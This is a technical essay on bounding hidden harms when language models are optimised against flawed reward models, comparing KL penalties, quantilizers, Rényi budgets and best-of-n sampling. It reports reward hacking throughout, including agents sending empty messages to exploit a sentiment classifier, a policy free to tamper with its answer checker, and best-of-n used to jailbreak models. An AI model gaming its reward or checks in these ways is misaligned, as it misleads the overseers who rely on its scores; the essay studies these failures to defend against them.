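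The choice matters if the scores change. Suppose somebody retrains the reward model and every score doubles. With β fixed at 50 cents, the assistant would now behave as it used to at 25 cents, and expected hidden cost would rise from €16 to €161. A budget of 0.47 nats would leave its behaviour unchanged. (A developer who resets the reference partway through training also restarts the count of nats.)

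Ziegler and colleagues used a third arrangement for some experiments, because runs with the same β and different random seeds ended up at quite different distances from the reference. They chose a target KL and adjusted β after each update:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{KL_t - KL_{target}}{KL_{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has not moved far enough. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The KL targets were 6 nats for making a story more descriptive and 10 nats for making it more cheerful.

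A KL target doesn't work as a safety limit, because the controller adjusts β only after the policy has moved. The controller also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, which pushes the policy further from the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05. The policy drifted so far that the penalty came to dominate the objective, and the reward began to fall midway through training. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

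The divergence is also hard to measure. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe the common practice of estimating KL from the log ratios of sampled replies and clipping each ratio at a threshold to keep training stable. A reply whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in ten has a log ratio of 11.5. If the threshold is 5, the estimated penalty includes less than half of that, and collecting more samples does not correct the error. If no such reply is sampled, the estimated penalty includes nothing for it.

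The cap on M also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this in an experiment where they knew the reward function and could estimate the best possible policy. After two million training samples, there was still a significant gap between the trained policy and that optimum, though longer training mostly closed it. If a network hasn't reached the optimum, its KL can still be measured, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much more likely any particular reply has become.

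### A one-in-a-million harm

So how bad can a policy be if all we know is its KL? Suppose that the reference distribution takes some harmful action with probability p, and a new policy takes it with probability x while leaving the proportions among all other actions alone. Its divergence is

$$D_{KL} = x \ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

Any other policy that causes the harm with probability x has at least this much divergence, so the formula gives the worst case. If p is one in a million and the budget is 1 nat, x is about 9.5%.

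A quantilizer's KL is at most ln(1/q), so a budget of 1 nat corresponds to q = 1/e, or about 0.37. That quantilizer can take the harmful action at most 2.7 times in a million. The same comparison applies to other KL budgets, including Ziegler and colleagues' two targets.

| KL budget | Highest harm probability within the budget | Highest for a quantilizer with q = e^(−budget) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
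| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 6 nats | 48% | 0.04% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

The KL figures are so high because they depend only on the logarithm of the harm's rarity. The harm probability cannot exceed (budget + 0.69)/ln(1/p), but this guarantee is weak. If the harm were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, a budget of 1 nat would still permit it 4.3% of the time, whereas the quantilizer's figure would fall by a factor of a million.

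The invoice assistant's base cost averages 50 cents per reply, and an adversary could concentrate all of it in one reply in a million that loses €500,000. A policy within 1 nat of the reference could then lose an average of about €47,500 per reply, while the quantilizer would lose an average of at most €1.36.

A system would use its budget this way only if the harmful action scored well. If that action alone scored above the rest, the policy in the calculation would be the highest-scoring policy the budget allows. If many harmless actions also scored well, most of the budget would go to them. Training also has to find the action, and two million samples from the initial policy would include a one-in-a-million reply only about twice. The calculation therefore shows what the budget rules out, but does not predict what the system will do.

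A tight KL budget protects against losses of modest size. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can rise by at most the square root of KL/2, which is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats. The expected hidden cost could therefore rise by at most 50 cents on routine messages, where the worst mistake costs €5, but by up to €50 on invoices.

### Is the loss from mixed objectives unbounded?

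Carey makes the stronger criticism that published methods combining reinforcement learning with imitation can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong, because they all maximise a weighted sum of the two objectives. Whether this is true depends on whether the method penalises single actions or whole distributions.

A rule that penalises single actions picks the one action that maximises

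$$r(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_{ref}(a)$$

(*When to use quantilization* prints this with a minus sign, which would reward unusual actions, but the argument clearly needs a plus.) With λ at 20 cents, the unchecked promise scores €1.62, the thorough draft €1.54 and the brief one €0.98, so the assistant sends the promise every time. M is 1,000 here, but with a continuous range of actions, like the angles of the robot's joint, M has no upper limit, so Carey is right about rules of this kind.

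A KL penalty applies to the distribution. With β at 20 cents, the assistant sends the promise 59% of the time. That is terrible for the company, but M is 586, and the formula caps it at e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Carey's proof of unbounded loss relies on an action with zero probability under the reference distribution, and any policy that takes such an action has infinite KL. If the scores are bounded, the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective therefore has a bounded expected hidden cost, so Carey's claim is too broad.

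This protection can fail in at least three ways. First, the scores may have no upper limit. Second, the designers may know only that the policy is within some KL budget, in which case the loss can grow without limit as the harmful action gets rarer. Third, the company may train a distribution but always send its most likely draft, as is common when people want consistent answers from a language model. At β = 20 cents, this would raise the share of replies that make a promise from 59% to 100%.

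### Heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL budget

For the first of those three cases, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such a policy using a high threshold t. The policy gives actions that score above t a total probability of c/t, without changing the relative probabilities among those actions or among the rest. The average score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the actions now scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(1/P), where P is the old probability of scoring above t. For a heavy-tailed score, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

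For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise the average score by 15 if it gives a 1% chance to actions that score above 1,000, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can get the same increase by giving a 1 in 100,000 chance to actions that score above a million, which requires only 0.0003 nats. If the score had an exponential tail instead, with P = e^(−t), raising the average by 15 would require at least about 12 nats.

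If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL can reach a very high proxy score while gaining almost no true value. This is because Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only a little when KL is small. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name slightly overstates the theorem, which predicts no gain rather than a disaster, but the result could be much worse if extreme errors tend to come with hidden harms.

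The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β may well avoid the problem, because the score and the KL would probably both grow without limit and true value could grow with them. They are more worried about capping the KL or holding it near a target, as the adaptive controller does. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the score is large and the KL can't increase, making each exploit more extreme raises the score more than maintaining quality does.

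Light-tailed errors are safer if they are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, if true value has no upper limit, the optimum's true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. Without independence, this can fail. In their counterexample, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for drafts whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the very highest scores go mostly to middling drafts with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores brings average true value back to where it started.

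Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse sampling from all actions above a score threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. They find that when the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the true value falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's bound on hidden cost still holds, but the benefit that was meant to justify the risk is lost.

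#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

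The KL penalty is a strong defence against strange text but a weak one against fluent text with a bad meaning, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the chat model gives the text. The gibberish string had a probability of around e^(−1340), so its negative logarithm was about 1,340. A harmful reply in ordinary English can easily have a probability of one in a million, which has a negative logarithm of about 14.

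These tests measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* leaves open how best to infer the error's tail from a sample, and newer work has not changed this much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to make the rewards in one of their experiments heavy-tailed artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures tails prompt by prompt, but on scores between 0 and 1, where a "heavy" tail means that many replies score close to the maximum. That is almost the opposite of a rare, enormous error, so a designer shouldn't treat a measurement of one as a measurement of the other.

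The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, which rules out infinite scores at any KL. But this can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with a stricter measure, the *Rényi divergence* of order α:

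$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_a \pi_{ref}(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence becomes KL as α approaches 1 and ln M as α grows without limit. For any α above 1, a fixed budget provably keeps the average score finite under tails like exp(−t^θ), including heavy ones, though the proof doesn't cover power laws. In the one-in-a-million example, a budget of 1 nat permits harm 9.5% of the time with KL, 0.13% with α = 2, and 0.00027% as α grows without limit.

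The best policy under a Rényi budget gives zero probability to actions below some score t and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2, the factor rises linearly with the score. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, the factor becomes nearly the same for every action above the threshold, and the policy approaches a quantilizer. Designers can therefore use α to choose a compromise between a KL penalty and a quantilizer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, higher orders kept the proxy score closer to a gold reward model's score than KL did, both with the artificial heavy tails and when an adversary searched for token sequences that fool the reward model.

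### Staying close to an imitation

A language model's reference distribution only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a system kept close to this distribution may still act unlike the people it imitates.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose the clerks never threaten a supplier, the model that imitates them does so in 0.3% of replies, and the optimised assistant copies the model exactly. The clerks' KL divergence from the model is very small and the assistant's is zero, but the assistant's KL divergence from the clerks is infinite because it does something they never do.

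More data may not fix this, according to a theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose the clerks have behaved sensibly on every invoice so far. That record fits the hypothesis that clerks behave sensibly, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they behave sensibly until the first invoice in Icelandic arrives and then do whatever maximises the score. No evidence can separate the two before that invoice arrives. The second hypothesis loses a factor of two in weight for each extra bit of program it needs, but "the first invoice in Icelandic" and "maximise the score" both take quite few bits to write.

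The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the strange behaviour. An optimised policy can wait for the unprecedented event and then switch to that behaviour. The whole switch adds no more KL than the length of that extra program, however long the new behaviour lasts. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

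No real network is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practice. They trained a copy of Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first tried a constant penalty per token. This penalty failed to restrain the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and when they raised the penalty, the agent learned nothing. They then built the network so that its total KL over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

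The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student then replied with empty messages, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, after which the original model also gave further silence a high probability. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents did the same, but less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

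Restricting a model to conversations that it produces once in 22,000 times gives a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a worried student with silence, so the policy was probably further from real people than from the model. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of silences, even though the KL per token was lower. A developer who watches only the KL per token could miss this. The experiment shows a policy using a small KL budget to lock a model into behaviour that the people it learned from would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because a silent teacher is not a catastrophe and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal.

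The proposed repair is a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give a threat probabilities of 0.3%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system stops and asks a person with the remaining probability. If one of the models describes the people correctly, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people themselves. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model. Even a perfect version would exclude only what the people never do, so the one-in-a-million calculation would still apply to anything they do very rarely.

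### Distance without direction

Some developers have stopped using the penalty. Training on mathematics and programming problems often has no KL term, because a program checks each answer and there is no learned reward model that could become unreliable as the policy changes. A checker's reward of 0 or 1 also can't be heavy-tailed.

Dropping the term still changes which solutions training favours. As β falls towards zero, the optimum becomes the reference distribution restricted to answers that pass. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate, so if a quarter of the reference answers pass, M is only 4. When β is exactly zero, every policy that always passes scores the same, even one that tampers with the checker. Only the starting point and the small steps of training then keep the policy near ordinary solutions.

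Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the penalty more broadly. They accept that staying near a reference can be useful, but argue that the penalty suppresses valuable improvements and hides the question of what the system should be optimising. Their method leaves out the penalty and changes the reward. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all rewards within some distance of the learned one, where regret is the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy. In their tests it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO.

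This is good evidence about average quality but weak evidence about rare harms, which hardly affect an average. The method also has a worrying limit in theory, because the best policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible replies as the designers allow for larger errors in the reward. For the invoice assistant, choosing uniformly among the three drafts would put an unchecked promise in a third of replies, at an average hidden cost of €167 per reply. With a KL penalty, the policy instead approaches the reference distribution, which is ordinary behaviour and a much better limit when the designers trust the score very little.

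The objection about direction is harder to answer. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every log ratio is zero and the KL penalty exerts no pull. The proxy alone decides which way the policy moves first, and the penalty only pulls it back afterwards. (Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early.) In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trace the damage to the sign of each reply's *advantage*, its score minus the average for its group. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the assistant compares two brief drafts, a thorough one and an unchecked promise, the average score is €1.75 and the promise has an advantage of plus €1.25. Its true advantage is large and negative, so every update on it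 goes in the wrong direction.

Ono and colleagues give less weight to replies whose sign would flip after a small change to the reward model's last layer. Their method beat the alternatives in most of their summarisation and instruction-following tests, as judged by a gold reward model. The method would not help with the promise if the reward model were confidently wrong about it.

Ziegler and colleagues once accidentally trained a model in exactly the wrong direction. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and, by coincidence, also reversed the KL penalty in a way that kept it working. The model kept writing fluent English while optimising for the worst possible ratings. The instructions had told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

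The penalty also does not correct the reward model's errors. Tang and colleagues compare the penalised objective under the learned reward with the same objective under the true reward. The KL term is identical in both, so it cancels, leaving the reward model's average error on the new policy's replies. They bound this error by the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is a divergence that averages the squared probability ratios. If that data comes from the reference distribution, the multiplier depends on the Rényi divergence of order 2, which can be large even when the KL is small.

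For instance, a reward model might be perfect except for one reply in a million, which it scores 1 when the right score is 0. Its root-mean-square error on reference replies would be 0.001, and an ordinary test set would probably miss the error. The policy that makes only that reply more likely, until its KL divergence from the reference is 1 nat, has a multiplier of 95 and an average error of 0.095. The quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a multiplier of 1.65, so its average error cannot exceed 0.0017.

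## Best-of-n sampling and its variants

Best-of-n sampling limits rare harms much better than a KL budget, because it can only return one of n samples from the reference model. It also needs no training, so a company can use it with a model it cannot change.

### Keeping the best of n drafts

When the assistant sends the highest-scoring of n independent drafts, it sends a brief reply only if all n are brief, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It avoids an unchecked promise only if none of the n drafts contains one, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. For invoices this gives:

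| n | Brief | Thorough | Unchecked promise | Average score | Expected hidden cost | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | €1.10 | €0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | 18.8% | 0.2% | €1.19 | €1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | €1.66 | €4.98 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 9.5% | €2.10 | €47.60 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | €2.63 | €316 | 4.56 |

The hidden cost at first grows almost exactly in proportion to n. To return an action, the system must have drawn it at least once. Each draw produces action a with probability π_ref(a), so the chance that any of the n draws does is at most n times as large. Writing π_n for the behaviour of best-of-n, we get

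$$\pi_n(a) \le n\,\pi_{ref}(a), \qquad E_{\pi_n}[C] \le n k$$

The maximum probability ratio M is therefore at most n. At n = 10, the bound is €5 and the actual cost is €4.98. At n = 1,000, the bound is €500 but the actual cost is €316, because many batches contain more than one promise and the assistant sends only one reply.

This proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds for any way of choosing among the n drafts. It would hold even if an attacker controlled the reward model, provided that the drafts still came from the reference distribution. However, the attacker could get close to the bound. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, people already use best-of-n to jailbreak models. Someone who picks the most harmful of 1,000 replies will find a one-in-a-thousand failure 63% of the time.

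### How far the chosen draft is from an ordinary one

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so we can describe a draft by its rank u, the share of the reference distribution that scores below it. If no two drafts tie, the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. All n ranks fall below u with probability uⁿ, and differentiating this gives the density of the chosen draft's rank:

$$f(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

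The same expression is the factor by which best-of-n changes a draft's probability. With n = 10, a draft at the very top becomes ten times as likely, a draft at the 77th percentile stays about as likely as before, and the median draft becomes about a fiftieth as likely. If the harmful drafts had mediocre scores, best-of-n would make them rarer. (A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same maximum ratio but applies it evenly to the whole top fraction.)

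The average rank of the chosen draft is n/(n+1), which is also the chance that it outscores a single ordinary draft. Beirami and colleagues proved that this win rate is an upper limit when ties are possible. The rate is 91% for ten drafts and 99% for a hundred, so going from ten to a hundred adds about eight percentage points but raises the limit on hidden harm tenfold.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of f(u). Under this density the average of ln u is −1/n, so

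$$D_{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten drafts, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand. Many papers had treated it as always exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. They showed how large the error can be using a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make that model always give the better output, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The invoice assistant has only three kinds of draft, so its KL at n = 10 is 0.89 nats rather than 1.40.

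The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice in one batch. If no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, or 0.02 nats when n is 100 and δ is one in a million. Long replies usually meet this condition. For short replies, which often don't, Beirami and colleagues suggest an estimate based on the reference probability of the reply that best-of-n returned. They conjecture that its average never understates the KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this.

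For rare harms, though, n gives a tighter bound than the KL does. Suppose the base policy commits a harm one time in a million. If we know only that another policy's KL from the base is 1.40 nats, that policy could commit the harm 13% of the time. If we also know that it is best-of-ten, the probability is at most ten in a million.

### A computing budget that is also a risk setting

People tend to choose n based on how many drafts their budget allows, but in plain best-of-n, n is also the only limit on harm that the reward model doesn't detect. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradeoff. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a very good reply, but a smaller n keeps the system among replies that the reward model can judge.

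If the price of computing fell by 90%, a company with a fixed budget could generate a hundred drafts per reply instead of ten. Its expected hidden cost on invoices would rise from about €5 to about €48 per reply, although nobody had decided to take more risk. Retries also increase the number of drafts. An employee who presses "regenerate" four times and keeps the highest-scoring of the five replies, each already the best of ten, is using the best of fifty.

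Some systems choose one block of text at a time, such as a paragraph, instead of a whole reply. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL with one-tenth the n, because a good opening and a good ending no longer have to appear in the same draft. But each choice can make its block n times as likely, so the maximum ratio, M, can reach nᵐ over m blocks. If the assistant writes five paragraphs and keeps the best of four drafts for each, it generates as much text as it would for four whole replies, but M can be as high as 1,024 instead of 4. A limit on n therefore limits risk only if the designers also know how often the system makes a choice.

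### How errors in the score grow with n

Huang and colleagues ask how much true value best-of-n loses because the reward model is wrong. They measure the reward model's error on ordinary replies:

$$\varepsilon^2 = E_{\pi_{ref}}\left[(\text{proxy score} - \text{true value})^2\right]$$

The loss is the average true value of some better policy, the comparator, minus that of best-of-n. It depends partly on how often the reference model writes the replies that the comparator prefers. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage* and measure it with a coefficient C, the average ratio of the comparator's probability of writing a reply to the reference model's. C is large when good replies are rare. For example, a comparator that always picks from the best tenth of replies has C = 10.

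Their main result is that, apart from a constant factor and for n large enough relative to C,

$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk that no draft in the batch is as good as the comparator's, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the damage from trusting the scores.

The square root arises for the same reason as the multiplier √(1 + χ²) in Tang and colleagues' bound. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is the average of π_n(a)/π_ref(a) over the replies it returns. This ratio never exceeds n, so the average absolute error on those replies is at most √n·ε.

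Losses of this size can happen. Suppose that 1% of drafts are worthless but score 0.5, while the rest are worth just under 0.5 and are scored correctly. Then ε is 0.05. A batch of 100 contains a worthless draft 63% of the time, and best-of-n sends it, for an average loss of 0.32. Now suppose that another reward model has the same ε, but only 0.25% of drafts are worthless and they score 1, while the rest are worth almost 1 and are scored correctly. A batch of 400 contains a worthless draft 63% of the time, and the average loss is 0.63, so four times as many drafts double the loss. For each n, the worst reward model has its error concentrated in about one draft in n, which barely affects an average over ordinary replies.

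As n grows, one term of the bound falls and the other rises, so the bound is lowest at an intermediate n. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, and leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the bound is 0.54 at n = 20, 0.19 at about n = 160, and 0.45 at n = 2,000. The best n grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a tenth multiplies the best n by about 4.6. Designers rarely know C or ε for a given prompt, so they can't calculate the best n directly. Khalaf's group instead finds it using a sample of true scores.

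The bound is also of little use for a particular reward model at very large n. True value only ranges from 0 to R, so the bound rules nothing out once √n·ε exceeds R. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a different bound that does not grow with n. It depends on the largest error on any possible reply, which nobody can estimate from a sample, rather than the average error on ordinary replies.

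For rare, expensive harms, the older bound of n times k is usually tighter. On invoices, the reward model is wrong by €500 on one draft in a thousand, so ε² is 250. At n = 10, the square-root bound allows a loss of €50, while n times k allows €5. Neither figure is easy to get, because if the company tested its reward model on 500 drafts, there would be a 61% chance that none contained an unchecked promise, and the model would appear to make no errors.

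### Stopping at the first acceptable draft

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below √(C·ε²), and that best-of-n often can't get that close even with the ideal n. Cutting ε to a tenth would cut the best possible guarantee tenfold, but that of best-of-n only about 4.6-fold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one number for computing and another for risk. The risk setting is a coefficient γ. (They write it as β, but it is the price of a different divergence from KL.)

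1. Draw N drafts from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(score − t, 0)/γ over the drafts equals 1. Sorting the drafts by score makes this quick.
3. Give each draft the weight max(score − t, 0)/γ. This is how many times as likely the draft should become.
4. Go through the drafts in the order they were drawn. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the weight that the highest possible score would have, and send the first one accepted.
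5. If no draft is accepted, send a fresh draft from the reference distribution.

For invoices with γ at 50 cents and a large N, the threshold is 60 cents. The weights are 0.8 for a brief draft, 2.8 for a thorough one and 4.8 for an unchecked promise, so the assistant accepts them 17%, 58% and 100% of the time. It rarely encounters a promise because it stops after about five drafts on average. Promises appear in 0.48% of replies, for an expected hidden cost of €2.40. Drawing a million drafts would not change this, since the assistant would almost never look at the later ones.

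In general, the threshold can't be lower than the average score minus γ, so with enough drafts the maximum probability ratio is at most

$$M \le 1 + \frac{\text{highest possible score} - \text{average reference score}}{\gamma}$$

The company can set this limit without knowing how many drafts its engineers will draw. The weight rises linearly with the score, as in the best policy under a Rényi budget of order 2. Huang and colleagues considered the exponential weights of a KL penalty, but with those weights, accepting drafts this way would take around e^(R/β) draws, or about 22,000 if R/β is 10.

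They tested the method on about a thousand primary-school maths problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly sampled from them, with a budget of 8,192 drafts. The figures below show the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model for the smallest of their four reward models (OASST) and the largest (ArmoRM).

| Reference model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
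|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n made every reference model worse. InferenceTimePessimism prevented this but gained almost nothing for the two Phi models. With the strong reward model, best-of-n beat the more cautious InferenceTimePessimism in all four cases, by more than ten points for Mistral. On a maths problem that Huang and colleagues examined, the best wrong answer scored lower under ArmoRM than the best right answer, so drawing more answers could only help.

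The table also favours the new method somewhat, because it uses the best γ for each case but the same very large n for best-of-n throughout. When n was tuned too, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues think this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. A policy that picks evenly among right answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, and they prove that well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal. The new method should do better when the comparator makes a few rare replies far more likely, as might happen with whole proofs. For example, a comparator could give 0.1% of its probability to a one-in-a-million reply and otherwise follow the reference. Its average probability ratio to the reference would be only about 2, but its largest would be 1,000.

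### Counting wins or counting euros

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that theory underrated best-of-n because it used the wrong measures. One was the reward model's squared error, which changes if every score is doubled, even though best-of-n still picks the same reply. Most reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of replies, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model puts two ordinary replies in the wrong order, and judge a policy by its *win rate*, how often its reply is truly better than one from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

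This fairly describes how developers evaluate chatbots, but a win rate does not account for stakes. On invoices, best-of-ten sends a truly better reply than the reference in 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half, yet it leaves the company about €3.92 per reply worse off. The win rate does not reflect this because a €500 loss counts as one defeat, the same as a brief reply losing to a thorough one. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average true value.

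They also find that a large n leads to reward hacking even by their measure. To address this, they propose a variant that penalises any probability a policy gives an action beyond M times the reference's. The penalty is zero exactly when no action is more than M times as likely as under the reference, which is the condition that bounds hidden cost. They prove that the variant's performance does not decline as n grows, and that the method of Huang and colleagues can have a far lower win rate.

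### Making the choice or the number of drafts random

In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the system still draws n drafts but makes the final choice at random. It picks draft i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(a_j)/\beta}}$$

where β is a temperature. Near zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, every draft has the same chance and the system reproduces the reference distribution. If n grows while β stays fixed, the output approaches the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, so a company can get the effect of that penalty without training anything. (Papers disagree about the notation. Khalaf and colleagues and Aminian and colleagues use the inverse of this temperature, so that a larger number means stronger optimisation.)

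The temperature gives designers a second limit on hidden cost. If the scores span a range R, every other draft in the batch has at least e^(−R/β) times the weight of the chosen one. It follows that

$$M \le \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-R/\beta}}$$

Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this expression. For the invoice assistant with β at €1, M is at most 4.5 with ten drafts, 7.3 with a thousand, and 7.4 with any number. The expected hidden cost stays below €3.70 however many drafts the company pays for.

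When the temperature β is low, the system needs many drafts before its output is close to the KL optimum. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. By this bound, about 140 drafts are enough to reduce the divergence to 0.01 nats when β is 0.5, but about 550,000 are needed to guarantee this when β is 0.1. With fewer drafts, the system optimises less strongly than intended for that β, so it errs on the side of caution.

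Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, but a suitable temperature reduced the fall. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with a proxy score that matched true value exactly except in the top 5% of 60,000 replies, where it was inversely related to true value. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n gained around 10% more true value than best-of-n. They chose the temperature using the true scores, which a company would not normally have.

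Soft best-of-n also loses an advantage of best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. In best-of-n, a score of a million counts for no more than a score just above the runner-up. Soft best-of-n uses exponential weights, so a single extremely high score can take nearly all the probability. Converting scores to percentiles first avoids this, and Khalaf and colleagues assume such a conversion in their theory.

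Their own method, *best-of-Poisson*, keeps the highest score but makes the number of drafts random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one so that there is always at least one draft, and then runs best-of-n. Averaging n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the possible values of n gives the density of the chosen draft's rank:

$$f(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The largest value, at u = 1, is μ + 1, which is also the average number of drafts. Expected hidden cost is therefore at most (μ + 1)k.

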